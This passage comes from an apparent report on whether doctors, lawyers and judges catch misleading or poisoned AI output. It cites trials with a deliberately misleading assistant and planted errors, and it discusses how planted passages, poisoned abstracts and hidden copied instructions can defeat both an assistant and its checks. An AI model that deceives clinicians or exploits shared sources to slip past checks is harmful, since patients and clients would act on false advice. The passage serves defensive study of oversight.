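The harmful assistant had instructions to mislead, but its training data and corpus had not been poisoned. The experiment is therefore most relevant to hidden instructions added by compromised software, as in the medical-advice trial. A model that reads a planted passage has no such instructions, so it may repeat the false claim once and then give correct advice when the doctor asks a follow-up question. For this reason, the 49% rate should not be applied to poisoned documents. Doctors' expertise and final say over treatment were not enough for them to recognise bad advice reliably, and that finding does carry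 over.

A smaller trial used planted errors, which are closer to a poisoned document than active steering is. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the trial, in which 44 physicians were given six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions containing serious planted errors. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower than those of the group that received correct suggestions, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

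A poisoned system can also earn a doctor's trust, because it answers most questions correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that imitated this situation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

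| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a usable product's would be, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors would occur in practice.

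The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that a model's explanations of its answers don't consistently reduce over-reliance on AI and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer more to AI when its answer is harder to verify. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the confidence intervals were extremely wide.

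### Lawyers and judges

No one seems to have published a comparable experiment in which an assistant deliberately misled lawyers or judges. The available evidence comes from mistakes in real cases. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in early sanctions cases often said they hadn't known AI could invent information, or that they had treated it like a curated legal database. These cases show that lawyers failed to check, so they aren't evidence that falsehoods survive a careful check.

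Judges have missed errors too. *Due Processing Cutting Through AI Hype and Doomerism in American Courtrooms*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, nonexistent allegations and misstated case outcomes. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check every authority, but nobody plays that role when a lawyer gives private advice or a doctor prescribes a drug.

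### What makes a check independent

A hospital can combine a graph-based screen with a doctor's review, but the benefit depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the screen misses 8.1% of harmful answers, as in Alber and colleagues' test, and doctors act on 49% of the harmful answers they see, as in Barrit and colleagues' experiment. If the screen's errors and the doctors' errors are unrelated, about 4% of harmful answers (0.081 × 0.49) lead to harmful decisions. If doctors accept every harmful answer that the screen misses, 8.1% do. These studies tested different kinds of answers, so the calculation only illustrates the principle. Doctors might also read less carefully once they know that an answer has passed a screen.

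An answer and its check are independent only if they have separate sources, maintainers and retrieval. If they share any of these, one attack can defeat both, as the table shows. In each case, the assistant retrieves from PubMed.

| How the hospital checks the answer | What the assistant and the check share | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Against the passages the assistant retrieved | Retrieval | One planted passage |
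| Against a graph mined from PubMed | Sources | One false abstract |
| Against a curated drug database that the same staff can edit | Maintainers | One insider or stolen password |
| Against a curated drug database run by another organisation, with its own search | None of these | Two separate attacks, or an error already in both sources |

Checking an answer with a different company's model is not enough if both models read the same poisoned passages. The answer may also contain hidden instructions that the assistant copied from a document, and the checking software has to read those too. A program that looks up drug names in a table would be safer here than a language model, but it could check fewer statements.

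A human check can also lose its independence. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that primary care physicians resisted AI mistakes better than laypeople, but deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. A pharmacist should therefore use a separately maintained drug reference to decide whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together before opening the assistant's answer. Doing this for every question would take up much of the time the assistant saves, so a hospital might require it only for drugs and decisions where a mistake could cause serious harm.
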